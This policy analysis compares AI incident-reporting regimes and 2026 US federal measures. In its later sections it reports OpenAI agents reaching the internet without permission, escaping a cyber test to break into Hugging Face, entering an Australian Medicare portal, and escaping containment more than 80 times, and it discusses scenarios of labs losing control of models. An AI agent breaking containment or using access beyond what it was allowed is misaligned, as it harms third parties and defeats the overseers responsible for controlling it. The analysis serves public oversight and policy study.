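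The Commission sent two sets of requests. The figure of more than 30 companies, often cited in press reports, refers to only one of them. According to Mondaq, the Commission asked those companies about copyright and training data because they had not published the required summaries. The other set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how companies monitored their models after release. The Commission did not initially name the companies that received this second set. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified OpenAI and Anthropic as companies the Commission had questioned.

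Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the companies had answered the safety questions and that the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, was analysing the replies. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents involving their models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said the companies had been filing incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Even with short deadlines and large fines, a regulator depends on companies noticing what their models have done.

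She said that requests for information were the first step and that investigations could follow. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement. By then there was no public sign of a fine, a compulsory evaluation or a restriction on any model.

Four months is a short time for a regulator with a new law, so this is weak evidence that the Commission will not use its stronger powers. But those powers may be politically hard to use. According to cash.ch, Virkkunen told reporters that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. She was appealing to the company's judgement, although the Commission could have restricted such a model itself.

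### The regimes compared

The table orders the regimes by the most serious consequence each law adds to a report. Every regime after the first also includes fines for failing to report.

| Most serious consequence | Regime | Who receives reports | Deadline for incidents | Maximum penalty for a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | White House commitments, 2023 | Mostly the public | None | None |
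| A penalty for not reporting | Reporting requirement, 2023 order | BIS | None | $10,000 under the Defense Production Act, possibly more under general law |
| A fine for not reporting | California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | $1 million per violation |
| A fine for not reporting | New York, RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
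| An outside audit | Illinois, SB 315 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| A restriction on the model | EU AI Act | AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |

The state laws carry tougher penalties than the 2023 order but, unlike the order, do not require developers to report training plans, cluster locations or the ownership of model weights. A developer in California could plan the largest training run in history without telling the state in advance, provided that it published its framework and later reported on the finished model. State officials will probably learn more than BIS did about how companies manage risk and when something goes wrong, but less about what companies plan to build next.

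### How much came from the 2023 order

Defenders of the 2023 order argue that it served as a template for later laws. The best evidence is its threshold for covered models, which was training with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The same words appear in California's definition of a frontier model and in the New York and Illinois laws. Lawmakers could have chosen many other numbers or ways of measuring a model, so they almost certainly borrowed the threshold from the order, directly or through earlier bills.

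All three states also improved on the order by counting the computing power used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major changes to a model, along with the original training. BIS had left open whether developers had to add up separate runs. But the states dropped the order's lower threshold for biological models, and they added the $500 million revenue test to spare smaller companies the heavier duties.

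The state laws and the order also both list weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that evade human control as dangers. This is weaker evidence of borrowing, because these dangers were already common in debates about AI safety.

Most of the mechanisms in California's law came from sources other than the 2023 order. In its findings, the legislature credits a state working group on frontier models and the governor's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, but does not mention the order. It also notes that the major developers had already made frontier AI frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The law's central requirement, that a company publish its safety rules and follow them, turns this voluntary practice into a duty. The 2023 order did not require published frameworks, incident reports within a fixed time or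 whistleblower protections, all of which California's law includes.

New York and Illinois modeled their laws on California's. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the Illinois law as building on the California and New York laws to create a state-driven national standard.

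Newsom's remark suggests that the order may have influenced the states partly through its revocation. But the revocation cannot be the whole explanation, because California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed, in 2024, while the federal reporting requirement was still in force. Some legislators evidently already thought that requirement was not enough.

The argument that the order served as a template is even weaker for Europe. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, more than two years before Biden signed the order. European negotiators agreed on the rules for general-purpose models about six weeks after he signed it, so the American threshold may have encouraged them to base theirs on computing power. But they set the threshold at a different level and added powers that the order lacked.

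The order gave later American lawmakers a convenient way to decide which models to cover and a working example of a government asking for reports. SB 53 or a similar law would probably have passed without the order, perhaps with a different threshold.

### The December 2025 order against state laws

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Among other measures, it directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states whose laws conflicted with that policy. It also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and try to withhold some broadband funding from the states that had them. About $21 billion was at stake, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

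The order also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, to start a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Trump had revoked another agency's reporting requirement less than eleven months earlier, and was now asking the FCC to consider a new one as a way to limit the states.

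Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, doubted that the FCC had the authority. The Communications Act lets the agency regulate telecommunications services, and AI models are not among them. BIS could at least cite section 705 of the Defense Production Act, but Bullock knew of no comparable power for the FCC. Even Lawrence Spiwak, who firmly supports overriding state AI laws, called an attempt to stretch the Communications Act this far "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

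The order could not cancel any state law. A leaked draft had criticised California's SB 53 by name, but the signed version did not, so the administration seems to have become less determined to attack that law. Bullock still thought that SB 53 and the RAISE Act would probably become targets, but he expected them to survive a claim that they unlawfully burden interstate commerce. In a 2023 case about pork, the Supreme Court held that such claims generally require discrimination against out-of-state businesses, which these laws do not involve. Latham & Watkins' *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards* (2025) advised companies to plan as if the state laws would stand for the time being.

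Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on 9 January 2026. It had filed no lawsuits when Baker Botts wrote about it, shortly before the order's first deadlines in March. Despite the pressure, New York finalised its law later in March and Illinois passed a stricter one in the summer.

The FCC proceeding had not displaced the state laws by July 2026. That month, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) described the requirements developers faced in several states, which were based on a common template that had "effectively become a national standard".

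All three state laws let officials accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own, but only if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. Illinois would also require the federal rule to include independent audits. BIS's unfinished rule would probably not have qualified in any of the three states, because it set no deadline for reporting an incident.

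## Claude Mythos and the return of federal review in 2026

In April 2026, when no federal reporting requirement was in force, Anthropic announced a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. Within two months, the Trump administration, which had opposed federal oversight of frontier models, was asking companies for frontier models before release. It had also used a different legal route to make a company switch off two of them.

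### How officials learned about Mythos

The model, Claude Mythos Preview, had identified thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. These are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not patched. A model that finds so many helps whoever gets it first, whether they want to fix the software or break into it. Anthropic first released Mythos to roughly 50 organisations through an early-access programme, Project Glasswing.

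Accounts of the policy response start with Anthropic's announcement. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the later executive order to it, and a law firm's note on Mondaq says the April release and OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5-Cyber reshaped the administration's approach. Neither says who first told officials or whether they heard before the public did.

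Anthropic seems likely to have warned federal officials privately before it announced Mythos. Its agreement with CAISI provided for access to major models before release, and a company about to announce such a tool had good reasons to tell the government first. But even if officials learned of Mythos only from the announcement, they had roughly two months before Anthropic released a related model, Claude Fable 5, to the public in June.

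Officials had advance warning because Anthropic chose to release the model in stages and describe what it could do. No federal rule required either. California's SB 53 had been in force since January, but its reports go to a state emergency office. A developer could have released a model to the public without warning federal officials.

### What a mandatory report might have added

This part is a counterfactual. Suppose that Trump had kept the 2023 order and that BIS had finished its quarterly rule as proposed.

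The order would probably have covered Mythos, since training it very likely took more than 10^26 operations. The order also covered software vulnerabilities, which were among its interim test areas.

The timing is less encouraging. Anthropic would have owed BIS a notice on 15 January 2026, covering its plans until mid-July, with answers to BIS's questions due on 14 February at the earliest. If it had tested the model's hacking skills by then, officials could have had the results well before the April announcement. If it had tested them in March, it could have held the results until the next round, with a notice due on 15 April and answers due no earlier than 15 May, when Mythos was already in the news.

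So a report might not have revealed the ability itself any sooner. It would have been more useful for three other things:

- Officials would have known in January that a large training run was under way or planned, which would have given them time to find testers.
- They would have known how Anthropic protected the weights. This matters more for Mythos than for most models, because a thief would have had the hacking tool without Anthropic's controls on who could use it.
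- BIS could have put the same questions to every company over the threshold. OpenAI's cyber model suggests that the ability was not peculiar to one developer, and a survey in February might have shown officials that before two companies told the world.

A report would not itself have fixed any software vulnerabilities, though. The Defense Production Act restricts what officials may disclose, so BIS could not simply have sent Anthropic's answers to the makers of the affected software. Early access let some organisations use the model on their own systems before a wider group had it, which a confidential filing with the Commerce Department could not have done.

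### From a mandatory draft to a voluntary order

The administration seems to have considered something much stricter than the requirement it had revoked. Tom's Hardware reports that officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the spring on a planned order, and that an early, unsigned draft would have required vetting before release. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that some officials publicly compared the idea to an "FDA for AI". The Food and Drug Administration decides whether a new drug may go on sale, so the comparison implied a power to halt models.

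The May draft dropped that idea. It described a voluntary framework, gave the government 90 days with a model and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, with technology executives in the Oval Office, but he cancelled the event because he did not like the text. He told reporters, "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way" of America's lead over China, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*.

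He signed a revised version twelve days later, without a ceremony. The revision cut the 90 days to 30. According to the note on Mondaq, this was the most significant change and a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions. The same day, Anthropic announced it was expanding access to Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 200.

### The terms of the June 2026 order

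The order, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design the framework. In outline, it works like this:

1. A developer with a model under development asks the government whether it counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials. The threshold comes from a classified benchmark of the model's cyber abilities.
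3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

A developer can decline at any step. If it never takes the first step, the NSA has no right to the model and may be unable to run its benchmark.

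The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although much of the press described them as a period before public release. If a company plans to release a model to hospitals and banks on 1 September and to everybody else on 1 October, the government could have it from 2 August, 60 days before the public. If a company skips the trusted partners, the government does not get the extra time between the two releases.

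The order sets a maximum of 30 days and no minimum. Thirty days would be longer than the week CAISI reportedly had with some earlier models, and close to the EU code's benchmark for most evaluations.

The order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. Unlike the 2023 order, it requires no information about training plans, computing clusters or the security of model weights.

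The 2026 order does more than the 2023 order to address what happens after a warning. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse to check newly found vulnerabilities and coordinate the distribution of patches, with AI companies and infrastructure operators taking part voluntarily. BIS had nothing comparable under the 2023 order. If a model finds a flaw in software that hundreds of rural hospitals use, an official is now responsible for helping get the fix to them.

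CAISI had already been testing unreleased models for the Trump administration before the order, though *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an alert from the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment. The order's new elements were the NSA's deciding role, the secret benchmark and the say in choosing early users.

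### The models that went offline in June

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government forced two models off the market. BIS ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, citing national security, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). BIS had also sent out the 2024 survey, but this time it used export controls rather than the Defense Production Act.

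Under US export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export", so a company may need a licence to serve a French customer in Ohio. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were American. The government did not publish the directive, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* had to rely on Anthropic's description of it.

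The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. In a letter to Anthropic that day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the company no longer needed an export licence for either model. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored customer access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

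On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had asked for this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to go ahead. OpenAI had therefore followed something very like the June order's procedure five weeks before the agencies finished designing it.

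### Is it licensing?

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, thinks these events amount to a licensing system in all but name. He accepts that no single step creates one, but argues that together they mean the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. Companies comply, he argues, because they saw what happened to Anthropic. In *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare in October, he asked, among other things, which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

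His account of the incentives is persuasive because an official's request carries more weight when the same government has just taken a rival's best models offline for 18 days. The law firm had similarly warned on Mondaq that declining to take part could bring national security scrutiny and damage a company's reputation.

His legal claim that the export controls starkly contradict the order's disclaimer is weaker, because the disclaimer limits only what the frontier-model section itself authorises. Another section preserves agencies' existing legal authority, so BIS could use its export powers without contradicting the text, although the combination looked odd.

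It is also early to call this a system, since the evidence is one suspension and one launch delayed by twelve days, both in June. A normal licensing regime has public criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right to appeal a refusal. The companies had none of these protections, so the arrangement is less like licensing and in some respects worse.

Conner does not object to a government power to halt models. He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. He worries about discretion exercised in secret, and gives a hypothetical example in which the administration names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic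 National Committee.

Cato Institute analyst Juan Londoño raised a similar concern, telling The Register, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, that the government's role in choosing early users could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was in such a conflict at the time, suing to overturn the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk.

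An opposite objection is that the framework reassures people without changing any release. Under the order, officials can examine a model for 30 days, but the company can release it even if they find something alarming. The public cannot check what they found. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as those at MITRE and MIT, do the assessments, and that the government publish criteria for trusted partners.

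These criticisms are compatible. A voluntary scheme backed by an unpredictable threat may have little effect on a company the government favours and a large effect on one it does not, and the difference may have little to do with how dangerous their models are.

OpenAI's strategy paper "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI" went further than the order. It called for mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release, along with independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* notes that such rules would also favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market. That suspicion is fair, but a leading developer was now asking for a stronger duty than the one Biden had imposed, which weakens the claim that industry would not tolerate a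 mandate. Anthropic was milder and called the order an important step for American leadership in AI.

### A framework that companies had to memorise

The agencies finished the framework on schedule by 1 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Officials presented it to selected companies three days later. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it, so companies outside the process, researchers and allied governments would have to guess what it contained.

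Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended those meetings. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they described a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The last two criteria had no clear definition. During the review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log everyone who used it. Various officials, rather than a single office, would take part in the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release.

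That last request makes the tests more realistic, but it also means officials examine a model late, after the company has spent its money and set a launch date. They would learn little about how a company uses an early version inside its own offices, where several of the summer's agent incidents began.

The exclusion of open models is harder to defend. Anyone can download an open model's weights, so nobody can recall it after release, and testing before release would seem to matter most for these models. A model's hacking ability does not depend on its licence, though the administration may have wanted to spare American open models a burden that their Chinese competitors do not face. The 2023 requirement applied to both open and closed models.

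Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a September story, reported that even the companies in the room did not get a copy of the framework. The White House did not let them scan or photograph it, so they were essentially relying on memory. One person said the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling developers they would know one when they made it. The framework also had no process for companies to report incidents publicly. A White House official responded only that work with industry on implementation was continuing.

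CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unreleased on 10 September, and Conner reported the same on 13 October. By early December, there was still no sign that the White House had published it.

### Voluntary access and compulsory reports

The table applies the five questions to the two federal schemes. The 2026 column combines the order's text with press reports about the framework.

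| Question | Compulsory reports, 2023 order | Voluntary access, June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| New to the government? | Yes for training plans, clusters and weight security; less so for test results | Officials can test the model themselves, though CAISI already did |
| Did it cover the danger? | Every model over the threshold, in four test areas | Cyber abilities, in closed models whose developers take part |
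| In time? | Plans early; no deadline before release for results | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Could someone understand it? | BIS had little experience of judging safety tests | NSA and other cyber specialists, but with staff cuts at one of the agencies |
| Could someone act on it? | No power to halt | No power to halt in the order; a clearinghouse for patches, and export controls in the background |

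The sceptics' complaint about duplication also applies to the 2026 scheme. Semafor expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. Beyond those, officials mainly gained a larger role for the NSA, whose specialists know more about attacking computers than almost anyone outside the companies.

The voluntary scheme has poor coverage. The order's benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not clearly qualify. The reported definition is broader and mentions national security risks in general, but companies have to guess what it includes. The government also has no more visibility into a developer that doesn't take part than it would have had in 2022.

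The main strength of voluntary access is timing, because a participating company gives officials the model while it can still delay the release. For a danger like that of Mythos, access in the weeks before release is more useful than a complete form that arrives the following quarter.

It is less certain that anyone could make good use of those weeks. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client alert, the law firm WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask how staffing and budget cuts have weakened the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), one of the agencies in charge of the framework. It also expects them to ask about leadership and staffing changes at CAISI, which the administration had by then renamed a second time, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The alert gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how much testing capacity the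 government lost. In the June 2026 order, the administration told the personnel office to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists, which suggests that it knew it was short of them.

The export controls gave officials something like a power to halt models, and BIS used them without any report under the 2023 order. This counts against the view that emergency action first requires a mandatory report. But the models were already on sale, and their maker had described them in detail. Officials could not have used the same power against a model they had never heard of.

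### The accord, the task force and the new Congress

The administration's later measures added no mandatory reporting. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on "super intelligence", the Associated Press reported. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Like the White House commitments of 2023, it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

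Five days later Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the force would reach out to AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. His appointment might improve the government's situational awareness, but outreach does not give the force the power to compel reports.

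The Justice Department then set up a task force to work with Clayton's. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the new task force will coordinate enforcement against foreign states, criminals and companies that misuse the technology. It also takes over the work of the group created in January to sue states over their AI laws. Its instructions call for promoting innovation "without burdensome regulation", so it seems unlikely to propose a new reporting duty.

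Proposals for compulsory disclosure came from outside the administration. In late October, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The 2023 order did not specifically require companies to report this. This information has become more important as models do more of the work of building their successors, because a government that only counts training runs could miss a developer whose research is speeding up.

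Senators had been discussing related ideas since September. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a proposal to let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Such a demand would go beyond the 2024 survey. Gold's *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026) describes another proposal, under which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure by certain companies.

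Two other texts combine reporting with a power to halt models. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, and that companies could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill covers only systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured testing. This leaves a gap, because the breach at the AI platform Hugging Face that preceded the bill involved an unreleased model in a test.

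Anthropic circulated its own draft bill to members of Congress. Developers would report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and registered outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Other federal agencies would lose any power to suspend a model.

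Involving a judge would protect companies from arbitrary orders but also slow the government down. The threshold is also very high for an emergency power. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents the leading labs had recently disclosed had caused damage or deaths on that scale, though the test concerns future risk, and a court might accept a small incident as a sign of a large one to come.

A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, comes from Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had objected to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, an objection that a new statute would meet. As introduced, the bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. An outline that Trahan released on 19 November would instead keep state laws that protect people better than the federal standard, but the revised text had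 not appeared a week later.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November midterms, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). They take over in January, and Lieu, whom House Democrats have since elected caucus chair, wants his bill passed before then. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* that he hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk next year. Trump would still have to sign whatever they agree on, or Congress would have to override his veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes both the scope and the timing of any law as uncertain.

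The new committee chairs can question agencies without a new law. WilmerHale expects them to use hearings, document requests and subpoenas to examine how agencies handle AI. A subpoena may be the quickest way for anyone outside the process to see the August framework.

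## The agent incidents of summer 2026 as a test of emergency action

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, though OpenAI did not log this until August. In July a large group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Defenders of the 2023 requirement had argued that reports would give officials a channel for emergency action. No federal reporting requirement was in force that summer, but the dates of both incidents are fairly well documented, so one can work out what officials would have learned under the unfinished 2024 rule, and how soon.

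### Reports as an early warning

*AI Emergency Preparedness*, by Akash Wasil and three co-authors, divides the government's task in an emergency into detection, escalation and response. Officials have to receive information about a threat and recognise it, pass it to the right senior people, and then intervene in time.

Reports mainly help with detection, through red-team results and notices of planned training runs. Wasil and his co-authors called the 2023 requirement a useful first step, but they also saw gaps at each stage:

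- If staff noticed a worrying ability during development, outside a formal safety test, the company would not have to tell anyone.
- A junior official who received an alarming report might not know where to send it, and a senior official might not see why, for example, a model's skill at AI research was a security problem.
- A company that did alert the government might not have to take any immediate action.

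Most of their remedies involve people talking to each other. They wanted officials to interview researchers at the top three to five developers regularly, perhaps every month. They also proposed a hotline with trained staff, resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants, emergency drills, and written plans with contact details for the right people at AI companies and computing providers.

In the paper's most extreme scenario, a company loses control of a model that is automating its own research. The paper argues that the government should halt the model's development and secure its weights within 48 hours. Section 4.2(a) gave officials no authority to do either, so the paper supports reporting only as one part of a much larger system.

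### Who knew about the Hugging Face attack

Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | One internal team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to a cyber test, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop | OpenAI's on-call staff |
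| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have compromised an internal server and takes it offline | OpenAI's incident responders |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Not OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an AI agent | The public, but not whose agent it was |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests | OpenAI |
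| 20 July | OpenAI finds the connection and tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its models' role | The public |

The agents obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that OpenAI had missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It said the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not understand in early July how much the agents were communicating with each other. The warning stalled inside the company before any government could have received it, whereas Wasil and his co-authors had worried that a warning would stall between a junior official and a senior one.

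Outsiders have checked only part of this account. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published a 91-page analysis on the same day, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the dates of the earlier warnings, which matter most for a test of early detection. OpenAI had little reason to invent missed warnings, but it could have left some out.

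### What American authorities heard

Federal officials knew about the attack by the week of OpenAI's announcement, but the date they first learned of it is not public. An unnamed source in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* said OpenAI had been in contact with the US government since learning of the breach. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but did not name an agency or give a date. If the source was right, the contact began on about 20 July, when OpenAI realised its own models were involved. That would be a week after the attack ended and a day before the public heard about it.

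The White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July, according to Revell (2026), in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*. The FBI declined to comment that day, as Combs (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*

Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a trade newsletter item relaying a POLITICO story, quotes Bonta as saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". The quotation does not show who contacted whom. It is also unclear whether OpenAI filed an incident report with the state's Office of Emergency Services under SB 53. The law's 15-day deadline would have been 4 August if the period began on 20 July. OpenAI may not have had to file a report, because nobody was hurt and SB 53's list of reportable incidents is narrow.

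OpenAI itself seems to have thought the law was too weak. In August it asked California to require developers to monitor models in training or testing for serious incidents, including breaches of a third party's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

Other officials had to ask for information after the fact. In early August, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, demanded transparency from OpenAI and told it to preserve its records of the intrusion (MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) summarises the letter). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026), says OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, but the company had only used it internally. A confidential report describing the model would at least have prevented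 that mistake.

The known number of incidents grew as OpenAI reviewed its records. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) described a small number of other cases in which its models had used exposed credentials on outside services. By 25 September, it had notified dozens of third parties, including some governments, of potentially harmful or unexpected activity. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity* cites press reports that the agents' activity had affected the Education Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commerce Department. The Commerce Department, which had once collected safety reports from AI companies, was apparently among the parties OpenAI notified.

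California later alleged in its complaint that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company itself reported that number to Bonta's office, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), and not every incident was a cyberattack. Bonta's office had subpoenaed OpenAI in October, but it isn't clear whether the company provided the figure in response.

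### The Medicare portal

The Australian incident took much longer to come to light. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). Somebody had asked it to research medical spending, and it retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

Documents tabled in Australia's parliament show that OpenAI's security team had logged the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On 10 September the team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there first saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the country's cyber security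 coordinator and its AI Safety Institute did not hear about the incident until nine days after the email.

The Australian prime minister's office learned of the portal breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took 54 days to find and log the breach and another 29 to report it, and the government took the remaining nine to pass the report on to the office.

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that "it took until September 10 before there was any notification at all," according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. Australia set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the incident strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

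### The 2024 rule applied to these dates

Even if the 2023 order had survived and BIS had finished the quarterly reporting rule it proposed in the Federal Register, neither incident would have created a duty to report. Only a large training run or computing cluster triggered the rule, which didn't cover breaking into another company's systems.

OpenAI would probably have been filing notices anyway. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model also involved, and its training very likely exceeded 10^26 operations. The table assumes that BIS sent its questions on the day each notice was due.

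| Notice due | Answers due | What OpenAI knew by the answer date |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | 15 May | Nothing about either incident |
| 15 July | 14 August | Its role in the Hugging Face attack, and the Medicare breach, logged by 12 August |
| 15 October | 14 November | Both incidents, which were already public |

The warnings of 26 May, 27 June and 5 July all fell between the April answers and the July notice. The July notice would have been due two days after the attack ended, when OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. If the July answers had covered the attack, BIS would have received them by 14 August, more than three weeks after OpenAI disclosed it publicly.

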